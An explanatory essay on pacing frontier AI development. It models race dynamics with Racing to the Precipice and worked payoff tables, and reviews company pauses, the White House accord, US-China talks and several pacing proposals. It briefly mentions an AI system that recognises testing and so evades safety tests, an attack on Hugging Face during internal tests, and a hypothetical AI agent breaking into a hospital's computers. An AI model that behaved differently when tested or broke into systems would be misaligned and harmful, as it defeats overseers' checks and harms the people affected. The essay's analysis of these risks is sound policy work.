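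Developers can decide when to launch as they see how safety work goes, rather than fixing the date in advance. Suppose the woman in the illustration thinks k is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.02, and that two years of research would reveal which. If developers launch now, she has an 80% chance of enjoying AGI. The best date fixed in advance would give her about an 83% chance. If they wait two years and then decide, she has about an 84% chance. Two wasted years would lower her chance by less than one percentage point, whereas nobody can undo a launch that goes wrong.

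Bostrom studies a similar policy, in which developers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer and launch it once the results are good enough. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers no longer hold back systems that are probably safe. His model assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail the tests, which wouldn't hold for a system that recognised it was being tested. Bostrom also warns that testing does little good unless the people in charge are willing and able to postpone a launch when the results are bad.

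## Can safety work keep up while companies and countries compete?

A company may think a delay would be worthwhile, but if it waits and its rivals don't, the world still faces much of the risk and the company loses its place in the market. So several developers could all hurry even though each wants everyone to wait.

### Why a race leads to less care

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

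Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a level of care s. The second team can win by taking slightly less care than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). It will therefore let the leader win only if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so the most care the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can afford a care level of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.3, the chance of disaster falls to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can better information about capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind also knows how much care it would have to give up to win.

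In a simpler example with invented numbers, two equally good developers can each be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100, losing 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If only one developer is fast, it wins 90% of the time. Otherwise each wins half the time. When both are careful, they have a 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so each can expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57. The last column shows what happens if losing is worth 70 instead.

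| What a developer and its rival do | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's payoff if losing is worth 20 | Developer's payoff if losing is worth 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5% | 57 | 80.8 |
| It is fast, its rival is careful | 20% | 73.6 | 77.6 |
| It is careful, its rival is fast | 20% | 22.4 | 58.4 |
| Both are fast | 35% | 39 | 55.3 |

When losing is worth 20, each developer does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. Each ends up with 39 instead of the 57 it would get if both were careful, and the risk of catastrophe is seven times as high. Once losing is worth more than about 62, as in the version where it is worth 70, each does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Companies or countries could raise the loser's share by agreeing in advance to share profits or access to the technology. A penalty for speed would also make being careful the better choice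 if it reduced a developer's payoff by more than 16.6, the amount a developer gains from speed when losing is worth 20.

Developers who think speed is more dangerous than this have a different problem, which is trusting each other. Suppose losing is again worth 20, but the risk is 40% if one developer is fast and 55% if both are. A developer whose rival is careful gets 57 by being careful and 55.2 by being fast. If its rival is fast, it gets 16.8 by being careful and 27 by being fast. Neither gains by cheating if the other is careful, but each needs to be at least 85% sure of that before being careful is the better choice. These developers could do without penalties if they had a reliable way to check on each other.

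### Have companies slowed down under pressure?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. One argument for the change is that a company that paused alone in a close race might let someone less careful take the lead. But Anthropic's commitment is now weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

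Both leading companies have since slowed down anyway. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost" and often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A developer in the second version of the example would likely make the same complaint.

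On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wants to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. InfoCom reports that Anthropic says no safety incident prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's pause followed several.

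Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". He says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. So for a delay of this length, the immediate pressure comes mostly from other American companies, which American law could bind.

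Developers in the first version of the example would not have paused. Perhaps the people running these companies think the risk is high enough to justify the cost. Another serious incident might also have cost them more than a short delay. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic, which had just gone public. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. But Amodei also wrote in his essay that Claude was helping the company replace outside software, which may have pleased investors more than the delay worried them.

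Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted delays of weeks, which is weaker evidence about whether they would accept a delay of a year. They also kept releasing advanced models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic has since paused further general releases of frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Elon Musk, who also supports pacing, expects research to continue at much the same speed while companies keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would limit misuse by customers, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests.

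### Can companies race to the top?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also make companies safer. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. If he is right, responsible practices help a company attract better staff, a benefit the two-developer example leaves out.

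The best recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed in September to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company had to slow down to do this, so it is little evidence of whether rivals would copy a delay that put them at a disadvantage. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says the companies are doing good things by letting evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised. Even well-meaning companies may limit access to protect trade secrets.

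Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead this race to the top, which encourages others to join both races. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He thinks a leading company's example has more influence, though he accepts that a company further back can still set one. The dispute could be partly settled by checking which practices rivals copied, and whether they copied them sooner when Anthropic was ahead.

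Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader gains if everyone slows down. That gives outsiders a reason to check the details of Amodei's proposals, though it doesn't make them wrong. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

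### What does the White House accord change?

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies agreed to have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
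- an independent committee of the board that oversees the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it creates no legal duties or penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising it. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test. But at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, as it has 120 days from early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility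 Accord* (2026).

None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI, so a company with working controls could race its competitors without breaking the accord. When companies gain by cutting corners, a promise without penalties does little to stop them beyond putting their reputations at risk.

The audits could still help companies that would be careful if they trusted their rivals. The audits would have to apply similar tests, and the companies would need to see one another's results. Trust also gets harder with more competitors. Five companies signed besides the chip maker Nvidia, so each has four rivals among the signatories. If each rival were independently 95% likely to keep its word, the chance that all four would do so is about 81%, below the 85% that the cautious developers in the example needed.

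### What have the United States and China agreed?

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, their governments agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue's subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI". Neither version mentions the speed of development. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

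The incident channel has a narrower use, which is to keep one country from mistaking an AI incident for a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation, if China believed it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on which ones to report to each other. Even then, the channel would be only as fast as the companies' own detection and reporting. OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise the alarm about the attack on Hugging Face.

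Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be about as much as relations between the United States and China allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later described a somewhat wider agenda for talks in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, it included best practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. Shared testing methods would be a modest step towards limiting the speed of development, because the two countries could not agree to stop at a given level of capability without a way to measure it.

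### Why does China object to pacing?

Amodei's September essay drew criticism in China. The *Global Times*, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, called its plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper also accused the United States of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI.

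This description is partly fair. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States. China would thus be asked to help slow AI under an arrangement designed to keep it behind. Amodei wants this because he thinks authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first. Someone who shares that view may think the arrangement justified, but it gives the Chinese government little reason to join.

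The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* shows how chip controls could help or harm safety. They increase the American lead, Δ, which gives American developers more time for safety work. But if they convince China that losing the race would leave it permanently dominated, they also increase the enmity, e. If the controls raised the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader could take no more care than before without risking its lead.

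Trump also opposes a slowdown, and Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". If both governments really believe this, they are in the first version of the example, and better information about each other's safety practices won't be enough. They would need a credible promise that the country that came second would get a share, or they would need to be more afraid of what winning might do to them.

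### Four proposals for controlling the pace

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Proposals for pacing differ on who has to act and how soon.

| Proposal | Who acts | What triggers a limit | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government, as part of an international effort | Not specified | The effort would develop the tools |
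| Amodei's essays | Companies, then lawmakers, then governments together | A large advance in capability, or safeguards that don't match a model's abilities | Embedded evaluators, tests and audits |
| OpenAI's limits | Developers, with the government's role left open | A capability threshold | Not settled; developers would have to demonstrate safeguards |
| *AI 2040* | The United States and China, then other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply | The approach of a runaway intelligence explosion, and later a pause at expert level | Public research and monitoring of data centres |

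The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Their support suggests that many people in rival companies would accept a limit that also bound their competitors. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

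Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He first proposes embedded evaluators, similar to the supervisors who work inside banks. He then wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, which may require government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law, for example, generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Agreement with authoritarian governments would be the hardest step.

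His November essay adds proposals for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Independent testers could examine the models, and the authorities could block training or use if a model posed an unacceptable risk. If a model had much greater capabilities, 60 to 90 days would have to pass before anyone could use it to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend that period.

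Even if all other work took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's current 14-day trial would allow 26. Such waits would limit how quickly AI systems could build their successors. But a company could avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as a large advance, or defeat its purpose by making each generation a bigger jump. Amodei also wants safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities, which would help with both problems if regulators could measure those capabilities well.

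Mowshowitz worries mainly that a company trying to evade the rules will write impressive risk reports that reveal little. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who would control the off switch, and that established companies would write the rules to keep others out. Amodei's proposal does require officials to follow clear procedures before they block a model. Courts could enforce those procedures, though a court case may take longer than a 90-day wait. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) think Amodei doesn't go far enough, and Representative Casar again called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

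OpenAI wants developers to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct next words in a passage, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, since monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

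That threshold addresses a problem that companies already have, but perplexity is a poor basis for an enforceable limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's essay of 22 November as the basis for the proposal. Pachocki accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could leave its perplexity unchanged and still build a much more capable agent. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they depend on its internal code. If *Racing to the Precipice* is right about the effects of information, publishing capabilities without an agreed limit might also make a close race more dangerous.

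### Plan A

The most ambitious of the four is the scenario that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announced under the name Plan A, which its authors call a recommendation and not a prediction. Without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, superintelligence would arrive in the scenario in 2030. With it, they delay superintelligence until 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives four principles for the agreement:

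1. Buy time by preventing AI research from accelerating explosively.
2. Make AI research public, including how developers train their models and what values they put into them.
3. Spread AI widely and let other companies and countries catch up.
4. Keep progress reversible, so that if the agreement fails, the countries destroy the data centres built since it began.

The last principle deals with a serious weakness of long pauses. If chips kept accumulating for years and the agreement then collapsed, countries would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Destroying the new data centres would bring them closer to where they started. But a country that left the agreement would have a reason to protect its own, so each country would need a way to ensure that the other's were destroyed.

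Each country would regulate its own companies and let the other countries verify what those companies were doing. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Even if a secret project had all of the remaining 1%, it would need 100 months to repeat a training run that took everyone else one month.

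That is reassuring only while training methods stay much the same. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, then after five years the secret project could repeat the same run in about a month. So the agreement would also have to slow down improvements in algorithms, which are harder to monitor than a building full of chips. Making research public would help outsiders spot unsafe work, but it would also help secret projects copy useful discoveries.

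Change would still feel fast under Plan A. In the mid-2030s, countries would pause at AI that outperforms top human experts and limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a dividend would support everyone else. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely. The plan answers the Chinese objection better than Amodei's does because it lets other countries catch up, but an American government that wants to win may find it unacceptable for the same reason. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing AI development in the United States would also slow it in China.

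The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He compares taking that risk to making everyone play Russian roulette, but thinks every alternative is worse. He doesn't expect people to solve the problems in time.

### Should a worried company stop alone?

If an agreement is that unlikely, companies need to decide what to do without one. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander argues against telling worried companies, employees and countries to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever their rivals do. He supports a global pause, but argues that people who campaign only for stopping may hurt the chances of getting through without a pause, while not making one much more likely. If the employees and companies most concerned about alignment leave, less careful people may build superintelligence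 instead.

Mowshowitz, who summarises and answers the essay on thezvi, thinks Alexander's best point is that a pause probably won't happen and many of the good outcomes would happen without one. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and the chance of a good outcome is 85% with a pause and 50% without one. The total chance of a good outcome is then 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 50% = 53.5%, and about five-sixths of it comes from worlds without a pause. A campaign that raised the chance of a pause from 10% to 12% would do more harm than good if it also lowered the chance of a good outcome without a pause by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

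Mowshowitz replies that many actions help both plans. A researcher who quits and explains why may persuade voters to support a pause and companies to be more careful. Alberto says safety concerns went mainstream after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan C would suffer if everyone who cared about alignment left. But one more resignation is a much smaller step, and he expects reasonable forms of stopping to help Plan C on balance. He also disputes Alexander's claim that there is a consensus for unilateral stopping.

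They also disagree about ethics. Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and he doesn't think it's enough that someone else would do it anyway. He rejects Alexander's comparison with the small economic effect of using an advanced model, because developing one contributes far more to the danger. His argument doesn't depend on whether quitting changes the outcome, so the calculation about Plan C can't be used to refute it. Someone who judges actions mainly by their results could still think it right to stay at a company and make it safer.

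Their estimates of success without a global pause matter as well, because if Plan C is almost certain to fail, little would be lost by damaging it. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is less sure than either, but sees several ways the risk could exceed 90%. For example, the companies might carry out a workable plan badly, or align AI successfully and then use it disastrously.

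*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that the effect of a whole company stopping depends on which companies are left. Suppose three companies have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.75, and the enmity is 0.8. The leader is 0.2 ahead, which allows it a care level of 0.25. If it drops out, the new leader is only 0.05 ahead, and the risk of disaster rises from 75% to 94%. But if the capabilities are 1, 0.95 and 0.5, the first company's departure gives the second a large lead, and the risk falls from 94% to 44%. This assumes that the new leader would use its lead to be careful. The calculation also leaves out any effect on public opinion, which is a large part of what Mowshowitz hopes to gain from people stopping.
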